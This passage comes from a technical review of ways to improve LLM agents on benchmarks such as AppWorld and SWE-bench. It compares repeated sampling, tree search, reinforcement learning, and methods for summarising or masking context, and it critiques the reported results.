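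The result depends heavily on how the final answer is chosen from the runs. At least one of four runs was correct on 69.1% of the questions. A vote among the four got 56.8%, barely more than a single run, while comparing the runs directly recovered about half of the possible gain. Replacing GPT-4.1 with other models in three of the four runs raised the share of questions with at least one correct run to 74.5%, even though all three models were weaker on their own. Mixing models helps because they make different mistakes, and a single frozen model lacks that advantage.

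The OPPO team also tried revision, in which the agent reflects on its progress during a single run. The agent scored 55.2% when it reflected at every step and 56.4% when it reflected only after very poorly rated steps. Both scores are within one question of the plain agent's.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits on 496 search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one run to four raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about half. But the agents often could not pick out a successful run, whether they voted, judged each run separately or compared runs in pairs. In some cases they did worse with more runs to choose from.

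Using GPT-5 as the judge did not close the gap, and GPT-5 usually did worse than the models judging their own work. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a model understands its own runs better than another model does. The result may also partly reflect their measure, which is the share of correct runs that a judge accepts. A judge that accepted every run would get a perfect score, so GPT-5 may have scored lower only because it was stricter.

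They also let single runs continue for longer. Most agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and sometimes failed with a larger budget on tasks they had solved with a smaller one. Adding summaries or feedback from GPT-5 raised some scores, but performance still levelled off. Adding steps to a single run is therefore not a reliable way to use extra computation either.

### Tree search

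Generating complete runs and choosing among them wastes computation if they all share a good beginning, or if a run has clearly failed after three steps. Tree search works on partial solutions instead. In Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023), the model proposes several next steps, rates the partial solutions they lead to, and continues from the promising ones. If a branch fails, it can return to an earlier point, which on a puzzle only requires generating more text.

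Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, by Andy Zhou and colleagues (2024), applies the idea to agents and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a state of the task, with a visit count c and a total value v. One round has four parts:

1. Starting at the root, follow the most promising child at each level until you reach the edge of the tree.
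2. Expand the tree there with a new action.
3. Estimate how good the resulting state is.
4. Back up the estimate by adding it to v, and 1 to c, for every node on the path to the root.

"Most promising" means the highest value of

v_i / c_i + C · √(ln c_p / c_i),

where i is the child, p its parent and C a constant. The first term is the child's average value so far. The second is large for children with few visits, so the search occasionally returns to a neglected branch.

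Suppose the agent has to list a user's playlists and can start by reading the documentation or guessing the parameters. The search has visited the documentation branch three times, with an average value of 0.7, and the guessing branch twice, with an average value of 0.4. Let C be 1.

| Total visits | Documentation: average | Selection value | Guess: average | Selection value | Next branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
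| 5 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 0.40 | 1.30 | Documentation |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.42 | 0.40 | 1.35 | Documentation |
| 7 | 0.64 | 1.26 | 0.40 | 1.39 | Guess |

In the first round, the search expands the documentation branch with a call that uses the right parameter, and the model rates the new state 0.9. The branch's average rises to 3.0/4 = 0.75. The next expansion stops after the first page of playlists, and the model rates it 0.2. The average falls to 3.2/5 = 0.64, so the search returns to the guess.

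All of this depends on the model's ratings being accurate. If it rated the incomplete list 0.9 because the list looked plausible, the search would keep building on a wrong answer. The GAIA results fit this: tree search did five points worse than a single run when the model scored candidates separately.

The other requirement is that the agent can try a second branch without the effects of the first. It can undo the first branch's actions, restore a saved copy of the environment, or predict the results of actions instead of taking them. This is necessary for actions such as sending an email, but not for reading documentation.

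### Roles inside a search

Roles and search are compatible. Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, in *SPIRAL*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, put three roles inside a Monte Carlo tree search, with one language model in all of them. The planner proposes an action, the simulator writes the output that the tool would probably return, and the critic rates the action. The value for backing up is

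R = αR_base + (1 − α)ρ,

where R_base measures whether the action is valid, ρ is the critic's rating and α is 0.5. The search runs for up to 50 rounds and never calls the real tools, so there is nothing to undo.

They tested it on two sets of tool-use tasks with five models. The results for two of the models show what the roles contribute.

| Method | Llama 3.3, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 3.3, HuggingFace | Llama 4, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 4, HuggingFace |
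|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | 94.9% | 92.5% | 58.0% | 76.4% |
| Vote among five | 94.4% | 93.8% | 60.0% | 77.1% |
| Plain tree search | 86.3% | 89.4% | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| SPIRAL without simulator | 92.9% | 69.5% | 81.0% | 55.3% |
| SPIRAL | 98.4% | 97.4% | 83.3% | 93.0% |

Voting added at most two points. Plain tree search did worse than a single chain in three of the four columns, and raising its budget from 15 to 50 rounds made little difference. The full system did best in every column and used fewer tokens than voting, although it made more calls. This is good evidence that the roles can matter more than the amount of computation, at least for planning.

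Zhang and colleagues also report large leads over LATS and Tree of Thoughts. On DailyLifeAPIs, their method scored 83.6% with Llama 4, compared with 67.4% for LATS and about 61% for Tree of Thoughts. In these comparisons, each method received only the tasks that a single chain had failed. Selecting tasks this way requires knowing which answers were wrong, so the figures do not measure what a user could achieve.

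A simulated result is also less useful on AppWorld than in a planning test, because the simulator can predict that a login returns a token, but not the token's value or how many playlists the user has. It would have to make these up, much as the corrector in the three-role pipeline makes up placeholders.

Li, Inan and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the simulator query the real environment with read-only requests, which are safe for any number of parallel runs. The simulator can also use Python to work out what the proposed action would return. It chooses each request after reading the previous result, which can save many requests when one record leads to the next. For example, with three lookups in a row and ten possible items at each, four requests are enough, whereas a simulator that had to choose all its requests in advance might need almost a thousand.

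On AppWorld with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, taking the best of 16 candidate runs instead of a single run raised success from 57.4% to 90.7% on easy tasks and from 33.3% to 63.6% on hard ones. An earlier method that predicted each result in one call, without looking anything up, reached 38.0% and 8.5% with 16 candidates. The first results are the strongest here for sampling on AppWorld, but they come from a far more capable model than Qwen3-8B, and each simulated step can take several calls. A small model that misreads documentation may also be a poor simulator.

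### Against the three-role pipeline

McClendon and colleagues cite self-consistency, Tree of Thoughts and SPIRAL but did not compare their pipeline with any of them. They also could have compared it with three plain runs of the same length, which would use about as many calls, since the pipeline makes up to three per step. If each plain run succeeded 5.4% of the time, at least one would succeed on at most 15% of tasks, compared with the pipeline's 8.9%. The true figure would be lower because tasks differ in difficulty, and the user would need to recognise the successful run. The runs would also need sampled decoding, since three greedy runs would mostly repeat one another.

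A vote across runs would probably not help here, because when about nineteen in twenty fail, the right result is rarely the most common one.

Separate runs share one advantage with the isolated corrector, in that each starts without the others' failed calls in its input. A run that gets stuck in a loop uses up only its own share of the budget. But sampling gives the model no new information. If the model never opens the documentation, further runs only produce more guesses at the parameter's name, while the corrector has the right name in its input. A sensible design might put the documentation into the prompt automatically and use the remaining calls for alternatives.

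| | Three-role pipeline | Self-consistency | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per step | Two, or three once the history is long | One per sample, plus any calls to group equivalent actions | At least one to propose and one to rate each new node, often dozens in total |
| Information used | Summary, draft code, documentation, last error | The same input for every sample | Real or simulated results of alternative steps, and their ratings |
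| Need for a checker | None, but nothing catches a bad patch | None, but answers must be comparable | A reliable rating at every node |
| Need for undo | None | None for votes on single actions; copies or resets for whole runs | Undo, saved copies or a simulator |
| Typical failure | Invented placeholder in a patch | Shared mistake wins the vote | Misleading rating attracts the search |

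## The case for putting the skill into the weights

The scaffold in the three-role pipeline gives the corrector documentation because Qwen3-8B so often fails to look it up. People who prefer training think that much of what scaffolds do is make up for bad habits like this one, which training could change, so a better model would need less scaffolding. Pu and colleagues go further and argue that researchers started building systems around the model because they mistook the limits of their own training methods for limits of training itself.

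The usual method is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts practice tasks, a program scores each run, and training updates the weights to make the actions in the better runs more likely. AppWorld suits this well because its tests can score any run and it can restore its databases for the next attempt.

### Reinforcement learning on AppWorld

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-32B with a method called LOOP. The agent attempts each task K times, and the reward r for a run is the share of the task's tests that it passes. LOOP then compares each run with the others on the same task:

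A_i = r_i − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

If one of four runs earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful run gets a score of +1 and each failed run gets −1/3. The update makes the tokens in runs with a positive score more likely and those in runs with a negative score less likely. LOOP needs only one copy of the model in memory because, unlike some other methods, it does not train a second network to predict rewards.

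Training Qwen2.5-32B on tasks from 24 scenarios raised its success rate on test-normal from 39.2% to 71.3%. That is about 54 more tasks per run, compared with six more for the three-role pipeline at full precision, though Qwen2.5-32B is four times as large as the pipeline's Qwen3-8B and started from a much better baseline. The changes in the agent's behaviour are more informative than the total. After training, it read the documentation more often, gave up less often after a failed call and invented fewer passwords. McClendon and colleagues built their corrector to deal with agents' failure to read the documentation, but it made the problem of invented passwords worse on hard tasks.

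Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, combined training with a scaffold that stays in use afterwards. In their method, SAGE, the agent writes its code as functions, and the scaffold saves those that run without error. The agent trains on pairs of tasks from the same scenario. It earns a bonus if it solves the second task using a function saved during the first, and the first attempt shares in the bonus if it also succeeded. Prompting alone did not get Qwen2.5-32B to use the library well, so Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune it on successful runs by stronger models before reinforcement learning.

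Compared with similar training without a library, SAGE raised task completion only from 69.2% to 72.0%, but it raised scenario completion from 51.8% to 60.7%. The agent also took fewer steps on average, 12.1 instead of 16.4, and wrote less than half as many tokens. In the main evaluation, however, the scaffold found functions from the same scenario by using the benchmark's own labels, which a real user's requests don't have. Wang and colleagues also had to build their own baseline because LOOP's code was not public. Apple has since released the code in a repository with the same title as the LOOP paper.

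Both methods gained far less than the one Pu and colleagues published in 2026. They noticed that earlier researchers, including those behind LOOP, had left out AppWorld's hardest training tasks because these seemed to do harm. Their explanation is that the researchers ran each task too few times. If every run of a task fails, the comparison between runs is empty and the model learns nothing from it. With success rate p and n independent runs, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

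1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 34% with eight runs and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues used 32 runs and kept the hard tasks. With eight runs, the final score fell by 16.4 points, though this also cut total practice to a quarter. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered the score by 6.0 points. Making more than one update from each batch of runs, so that the model sometimes learned from runs by an older version of itself, lowered it by 17.4 points. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

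Trained this way, Qwen3-14B went from 32.4% to 83.2% on test-normal, averaged over four runs. The training took 90 updates. Each update used 32 runs per task on 90 tasks, for a total of 259,200 runs of up to 50 steps each.

Pu and colleagues compare their result with published scores for other systems. The table shows some of these scores, including those for CUGA (a multi-agent system built on GPT-4.1) and ReMe (a memory system).

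| System | Model | Trained on AppWorld | Tasks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Yes | 86.9% | 80.4% |
| LOOP | Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 72.6% | 53.6% |
| SAGE | Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 72.0% | 60.7% |
| Plain ReAct agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| CUGA | GPT-4.1 | No | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| ReMe | Qwen3-14B | No | 42.0% | – |

The comparison with ReMe is the most useful because both systems use Qwen3-14B. The trained model scores about twice as high and needs no memory system. The set-ups differ in other ways, but differences in prompts or decoding can't explain a gap of more than 40 points. The plain Sonnet agent's result is also consistent with putting the skill into the weights, since a model that is already good at such tasks reaches 83.9% with almost no scaffolding.

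Training also beat repeated sampling here. The untrained Qwen3-14B solved 58.9% of the tasks at least once in four runs, well below what the trained model achieved in a single run. Four samples are too few to support Pu and colleagues' conclusion that training added abilities that resampling cannot reach. Codex had a hundred attempts at each problem, and nobody knows how many tasks the untrained Qwen3-14B would solve with that many.

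Another result suggests that skill can replace some of the scaffold's help. Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 and the token limit from about 32,000 to 61,000 added almost ten points to the untrained model's score but fewer than four to the trained model's.

### Added agents and strong models

If a better model needs less structure, extra agents should help less as the single agent improves. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by comparing single agents with four multi-agent designs across 180 configurations, using models from three companies and four benchmarks. In the December 2025 version, their statistical model predicted little or no benefit from added agents once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. On a planning task where each step depends on the previous one, every multi-agent design did considerably worse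 than the single agent.

I would treat the 45% threshold as a rough figure, because it depends on which benchmarks were averaged. Some decline in the benefit is almost inevitable, since a strong single agent has fewer failures left to fix. SPIRAL, the tree search with three roles, still helped Llama 3.3 on planning tasks that the model mostly solved without the extra roles. Qwen3-8B is far below the threshold on AppWorld, so the 45% result is compatible with the pipeline's small gain. But it also suggests that training the model first could eliminate that gain. Nobody seems to have tested this by putting the three-role pipeline around a trained agent.

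### Training the summariser

However well an agent is trained, it still has to drop or summarise part of its history when a task outgrows the context window. Some recent work therefore keeps the summariser and trains the model to summarise too.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much the summaries matter. GLM-4.7-Flash worked on bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and one of three models wrote a summary whenever the context window filled up. The agent fixed 49.0% of the bugs with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with those by Qwen3.5-27B. There was only about one summary per task, so a single summary seems to have made a considerable difference.

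The test used 200 tasks, so the gap between the best and worst summariser is 13 tasks. If each score came from one run, the gap could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19 on a simple significance test). It is also unclear why some summaries were better. The summariser was told to include unfinished work and a possible next step as well as a record of events, so a stronger model could have contributed some of the reasoning.

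During CompactionRL training, the model summarises its history when its context window is nearly full, then continues from the summary and the last two steps. If the run succeeds, the update makes the summary's tokens more likely, along with the actions. The table compares this with two simpler ways of training, for GLM-4.7-Flash and the larger GLM-4.5-Air. All the agents could use summaries during the test. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

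| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without summaries | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With summaries, but only actions rewarded | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The second row shows that adding the scaffold after training can lower a model's score. The Flash model trained this way scored 52.5% on SWE-bench when tested without summaries, and about four points lower with them. Before training, summaries had raised its score by three points. The weights had apparently adapted to a full history. Summaries helped Air both before and after training.

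On SWE-bench, most of CompactionRL's improvement over the untrained models came from training them to continue from a summary. Rewarding the summaries themselves added less than two points. On Terminal-Bench, rewarding the summaries added 7.8 points for Flash and 4.5 for Air, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks.

Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed during this training. In one example from a model trained without summaries, the summary reported an old database error as current, although a later test had passed. The agent kept debugging the resolved error and failed the task. A summariser in AppWorld could make the same mistake with an expired access token.

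### Crediting one summary among many decisions

A reward for the whole run is a crude way to judge a summary, because the agent can write an excellent summary and still fail fifty steps later for another reason. Li and colleagues train a second network to estimate how promising each point in a run is. They also multiply the credit for each part of the run by λᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote after that part and λ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, this factor is about 0.37. For Air, removing the factor lowered the SWE-bench score from 66.4% to 63.0%. But all the credit still comes from the final result.

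Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, suggest a more direct test. A good summary should leave the agent's behaviour as it would have been with the full history. After each summary, the agent continues as usual, and the training program calculates the probability of each next token twice, once given the summary and once given the full history. The difference between the two is the "distortion":

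D = Σ KL( π_θ(· | h̃, s) ‖ π_θ(· | h, s) )

Here h is the full history, h̃ is the history with the summary in it, and s is whatever the agent has written and received since the summary. The sum runs over the tokens the agent writes until the next summary or the end of the run. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose the agent can either reuse its access token or log in again, and would reuse the token with probability 0.9 given the full history. If the summary leaves the token out, that probability might fall to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76. If the summary keeps the token and the probability is 0.85, the divergence is only about 0.01. The program can distinguish the two summaries even if both runs fail for an unrelated reason.

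RECAP uses the distortion both to reward summaries that cause little of it and to train the agent to act after a summary as it would have acted with the full history. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-4B and a 32,000-token window. On SWE-bench Verified, training on task success alone raised the score from 45.8% to 46.8%, while RECAP raised it to 51.1%. On a set of only 150 difficult search questions, training on task success alone raised the score from 40.7% to 58.2%, and RECAP raised it to 62.8%.

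The reward for summaries did little by itself, raising the SWE-bench score to 47.9% and lowering the search score to 56.7%. With the second part alone, the scores were 47.1% on SWE-bench and 60.3% on search, so the large gain on SWE-bench required both parts.

RECAP treats behaviour with the full history as the standard to imitate, which is almost the opposite of the idea behind history isolation. If the full history makes a model repeat its failed calls, as in Gumaan's experiments, a summary that breaks the loop counts as a distortion by that standard. The reward for success favours such a summary, but the conflict with imitation may matter for a model as prone to loops as Qwen3-8B.

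### Scaffolds that disappear after training

A scaffold can also serve as a training aid. The model practises with advice in its prompt and is then tested without the advice. This addresses the problem that Pu and colleagues described, because the advice can give the model a few successes to learn from on a task where every run would otherwise fail.

In *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 writes advice for a student model, a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. Every ten updates, GPT-5.5 reads some of the student's runs, identifies why it fails and revises the advice. In the household game ALFWorld, the student often found the object it had to examine but did not take it to the lamp, so GPT-5.5 added that step to the advice. GPT-5.5 tests each piece of advice on held-out tasks before using it, and reduces the advice once the student does well without it.

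Without any advice at test time, the student succeeded on 93.9% of tasks, compared with 86.7% for the same kind of training without scaffolds. The gap may be larger, because 93.9% is a plain average over six types of task, and the same average for the baseline is 84.6%.

Even as a training aid, a badly managed scaffold is evidently worse than none. Normally, at most half of the practice groups received general advice. When all of them did, the final score was 86.0%, slightly below the baseline, presumably because the student never practised alone. The score was 79.8% when GPT-5.5 had not tested the advice first, and 78.6% when the advice came from a fixed library.

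Zhang and colleagues do not report how the trained student performs with the advice left in, so we cannot tell from their result how much of the advice the student absorbed. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. Its scaffold also grows when the student is weak and shrinks as the student improves. The tests used two Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and a simulated shopping site.

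| Model and task | Ordinary training | PATS, scaffold left on | PATS, scaffold removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, household game | 67.9% | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| 7B, household game | 71.7% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| 1.5B, shopping | 52.8% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| 7B, shopping | 57.6% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

Removing the scaffold made almost no difference in three of the four cases, and the three-point drop in the fourth is within the variation between training runs. By contrast, the 1.5B model scored 71.9% in the household game with SkillRL, which keeps adding to a library of advice, but only 47.4% when the library was removed.

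Some of the gain over ordinary training comes from an earlier step, in which the PATS students learned from examples how to read and apply such advice. With that step followed by ordinary training, but without the changing scaffold, the 1.5B model reached 73.6% in the household game.

A smaller experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that models absorb advice gradually. After 50 updates with a fixed set of advice, a 1.5B model succeeded 23.0% of the time without the advice and 34.4% with it. A model trained without the advice reached 17.7%. These scores varied by six to eight points between runs, and the test covered only two game files, but it is plausible that the model had learned part of the advice and still benefited from reading the rest.

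These students absorbed general advice, such as which step comes next in a type of task. By analogy, training could teach Qwen3-8B to read an endpoint's documentation before calling it, as LOOP taught a larger model. Training could not teach it the access token for tomorrow's session or the parameters of an app that does not exist yet, so these must be in the input each time.

### The reply from people with frozen models

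Many people cannot train a model this way. Those who rent one through an API may have no access to its weights, and those who run one themselves may have a single 24 GB card, as in the three-role experiment. CompactionRL used 64 data-centre cards for 15 hours with the smaller model and 23 hours with the larger. This objection is weaker for small open models, because one group can train the model and everyone else can download it, as with Team-ACE's version of Qwen3-8B.

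Training also needs a reliable score and an environment where failure is harmless. Pu and colleagues could run each task thousands of times because AppWorld checks the result and resets itself. A company that wants an agent for its own accounts would first have to build a simulator and write tests, whereas it could write instructions for a corrector in an afternoon.

A scaffold should also adapt more easily when an app changes, since it can fetch the new documentation. But trained skill can carry over to new apps too. Training raised the score of Pu and colleagues' model from 19.7% to 66.1% on test-challenge, which includes apps not used in training.

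Better models have not made summaries obsolete either. The developers of GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion weights, used CompactionRL in its training. Results on AppWorld may understate the need for summaries, because its tasks are short enough for a strong model such as MiniMax-M3 to reach 85.7% with its full history. A longer window is an alternative to summaries, but it did no better in Li and colleagues' comparison. Air scored 64.0% on SWE-bench when trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no summaries, and 66.4% with CompactionRL and an 80,000-token window.

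The two approaches could also complement each other. If a frozen model almost never succeeds, reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from, and a scaffold that produces a few more makes training easier to start. At the plain Qwen3-8B agent's success rate of 5.4%, a group of eight runs would contain both a success and a failure about 36% of the time. At the pipeline's 8.9%, this would rise to 53%. These figures assume the same success rate on every task, but at full precision all the pipeline's successes were on easy tasks, so the medium and hard ones would still provide no training signal. Still, a gain of six tasks, though too small to matter much to a user, might be more useful as a source of training data.

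## Does a summary keep what the agent needs?

When a history outgrows the context window, the scaffold has to remove something. It can drop the oldest turns, where a turn is one action and its output. It can mask old outputs by replacing them with a short placeholder, while keeping the agent's own code and reasoning. Or it can have a model write a summary, as the three-role pipeline does. Simpler methods often do about as well as summaries, though many agent products use summaries.

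### The same history shortened three ways

Suppose a user asks for the title of the shortest playlist in a Spotify library. The agent has taken four turns, and the scaffold keeps the last two in full.

| Turn | Code | Output | Oldest turns dropped | Old outputs masked | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs in, stores the access token in `token` | The token | Nothing left | Code only | "Logged in. Token is in `token`." |
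| 2 | Prints the documentation for the playlist endpoint | The documentation | Nothing left | Code only | "`page_limit` can be at most 20." |
| 3 | Requests the first page | 20 playlists | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| 4 | Requests the second page | 3 playlists | Everything | Everything | Everything |

Dropping turns does less damage here than one might expect, because the code in turns 3 and 4 uses `token` and `page_limit`, so both names are still in the input. If the agent then works on something else for a few turns, the names disappear. Masking keeps them for the whole run because it keeps the agent's code. A summary can keep anything, including the token's value, but only if the model picks the right facts and copies them correctly.

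Masking slows the growth of the history but does not stop it, because code and reasoning still accumulate. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) tests a model that keeps its reasoning from every turn. Masking sometimes frees too little space for this model, and the scaffold then deletes the oldest reasoning and, if necessary, whole turns. Repeated summaries keep the history within a limit, as long as the model actually writes them. In the same paper's version of MemGPT, when tools were available, the model responded to about a third of summary requests with a tool call instead of a summary.

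### Masking and summarising on software bugs

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared masking with summarising on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Masking kept the last ten outputs. The summariser condensed 21 turns at a time and left the last ten turns unchanged. The table shows the share of bugs fixed and the average cost per bug.

| Model | Full history | Outputs masked | Summary |
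|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking and summaries each cut the cost by roughly half in four of the five configurations. Averaged over all five, the success rate was 33.3% with the full history, 33.3% with masking and 32.4% with summaries. Summaries beat masking in three configurations, but never by more than one percentage point.

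Gemini with thinking, in the last row, is the exception. It lost four points with masking and nine with summaries, the only statistically significant changes in success. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) suggests that a capable model can still use old outputs that would distract a weaker one, which may explain the losses. But Qwen3-Coder fixed more bugs than Gemini and lost nothing, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

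Summaries also made some runs longer. With thinking turned off, Gemini averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues think summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the total cost.

Masking needs some tuning. In OpenHands, another scaffold for software agents, a window of ten outputs worked badly and one of 58 worked well. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, so a short window can fill up with retries. Masking first and summarising only after 43 turns was 7% cheaper than masking alone, though they tested this on only 50 bugs.

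The savings depend on what the provider charges for text the server has already processed. Each newly masked output, like a new summary, forces the server to process the rest of the prompt again. In one test in *Context Has a Price* (2026), where reused text cost a tenth of the normal price, masking at every turn cost almost 40% more than leaving the history alone. A version that waited until masking would pay for itself cost 13% less than the full history. Masking also reduced the number of runs that failed by hitting the context limit from 21 to between 4 and 6.

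These results may not carry over to AppWorld. Masking had a lot to remove because software agents read whole files and long test logs. Tool outputs made up about 84% of an average turn in Lindenbauer and colleagues' preliminary test. A small model that loops is a harder case for masking, which removes the error message but keeps the failed call. In Gumaan's experiments, the failed call caused most of the repetition.

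### Better instructions for the summariser

A summary is only as good as the model's choice of what to keep, and the instructions influence that choice. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACON*, improved the instructions without changing any weights:

1. Run the agent on the training tasks twice, once with its full history and once with summaries.
2. Collect the tasks that it solves with the full history but fails with summaries.
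3. Have a strong model (OpenAI's o3) compare the two versions of the history and describe what the summaries lost.
4. Have it rewrite the instructions accordingly, in several versions, and keep the version that works best on the collected tasks.

In a further round, the strong model reviews tasks that the agent solved with summaries, notes which information the agent used, and trims the instructions to require only that information. The rewriting cost less than $2 per benchmark, on top of about $20 for the runs on AppWorld.

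The results below are for AppWorld's test-normal set. GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the summariser, and it summarised the history whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens.

| History | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80.7% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| Oldest turns dropped | 84.2% | 39.6% | 15.9% | 45.8% |
| Summary, plain instructions | 66.7% | 41.7% | 23.8% | 43.5% |
| Summary, after the first round | 77.2% | 50.0% | 28.6% | 51.2% |
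| Summary, after both rounds | 86.0% | 56.2% | 30.2% | 56.5% |

With the plain summary, GPT-4.1 solved 21 fewer tasks than the 94 it solved with its full history, which was slightly worse than dropping old turns. The final instructions recovered all of that loss on average, but the agent solved seven more easy and medium tasks than with its full history and six fewer hard ones. It also needed 22.8 steps per task instead of 16.1.

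The method's main idea is to compare successful and failed runs, but this comparison may matter less than it seems. When the strong model read only the failed runs, the score after the first round was 50.6%, compared with 51.2% when it read both, a difference of one task.

The summariser of McClendon and colleagues is more like the improved version than the plain one, which counts in its favour, because its instructions already list what an AppWorld agent needs. But GPT-4.1 follows instructions much better than Qwen3-8B, and a small model given a good list of what to keep may still copy those details incorrectly.

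Kang and colleagues also report that a smaller agent, Qwen3-14B, rose from 25.6% to 33.9% on AppWorld when it worked with summaries. But they had fine-tuned the agent on GPT-4.1's runs and fine-tuned the summariser too, so the gain doesn't show that summaries help a small frozen model by removing distractions. The agent that worked with summaries also seems to have been trained on runs that contained them. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, summarising for GPT-4.1, kept more than 95% of the original performance. This shows that a model of that size can learn the job, but not that it can do it untrained.

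### What happens right after a summary

A drop in the success rate does not show how a summary affects the agent. To examine this, Min and colleagues compared summarising the history with dropping its oldest turns. They tested MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld's 147 training and development tasks, using the summariser from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Dropping turns did as well as summarising or slightly better when the history was limited to 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. Summarising did better only at the tightest limit, below 4,000 tokens, with a success rate of 72.8% against 42.2%.

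Dropping older turns can compete with summarising them because AppWorld's apps keep their data. An agent that no longer has the list of playlists in its input can request it again, which takes an extra step but loses nothing permanently. The recent turns also stay unchanged, so the agent has an exact record of what it just did.

A summary seems to lose detail from that record. In one test, Min and colleagues gave the model different versions of the same history and sampled its next action 24 times for each. They measured how far the actions differed from those with the full history, where 0 means no difference. With an old summary plus the full text of the recent turns, the difference was 0.149. It rose to 0.233 when the summariser included those turns in a new summary, and to 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, the new summary preserved only about 40% of the effect that the full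 text of those turns had on the model's actions.

Another test covered the end of a task, when the agent only has to report that it has finished. The agent did so in 44.6% of samples with summaries at a 2,000-token limit, 66.6% with the full history and 77.2% with the oldest turns dropped. When it didn't report finishing, it often kept working.

The most direct evidence comes from matched continuations. Min and colleagues restored AppWorld to its exact state at 590 points where the summariser had run, then let the agent continue for up to five actions, several times with the unsummarised text and several times with the summary. Everything else was the same, so a consistent difference must come from the summary. With the summary, the agent's first action was blocked more often, by 0.108 on average, or about one extra error for every nine summaries. Repeated requests rose by only 0.031 on the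 first action, then by more from the second action onwards. We would expect this pattern if the agent loses information, runs into an error and then goes back to look for what it lost.

### Using the continuations to rewrite the instructions

The same comparison can grade a summary. Let G be the number of blocked or repeated actions in a short continuation. The burden of a summary s is

ΔG(s) = E[G after the summary] − E[G with the text before it].

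If the agent averages 0.4 such actions with the earlier text and 1.0 with the summary, the burden is 0.6. Subtracting the 0.4 accounts for mistakes the agent makes even without a summary.

Min and colleagues built a method, TRACE, on this measure. For each of 12 points in the training runs, they had the summariser write three summaries and kept the best and the worst. MiniMax-M3 then read the 12 pairs and proposed five new sets of instructions for the summariser. The researchers chose the set with which the agent solved the most development tasks in each of two runs.

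The results below come from the separate test-normal set, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. "Both" is the share of tasks the agent solved in both runs. LLMLingua-2 is a program that deletes individual words it rates as unimportant, and Hermes is another agent framework with its own summariser.

| History | MiniMax-M3, average | MiniMax-M3, both | Kimi-K2.7-Code, average | Kimi-K2.7-Code, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
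| Full | 85.7% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 73.8% |
| Oldest turns dropped | 63.7% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 47.0% |
| Words deleted (LLMLingua-2) | 68.2% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 26.8% |
| OpenClaw summary | 71.4% | 59.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes summary | 65.2% | 49.4% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| ACON summary, first round | 62.5% | 44.6% | 40.2% | 27.4% |
| ACON summary, both rounds | 62.2% | 47.0% | 42.9% | 31.0% |
| TRACE summary | 77.1% | 67.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% |

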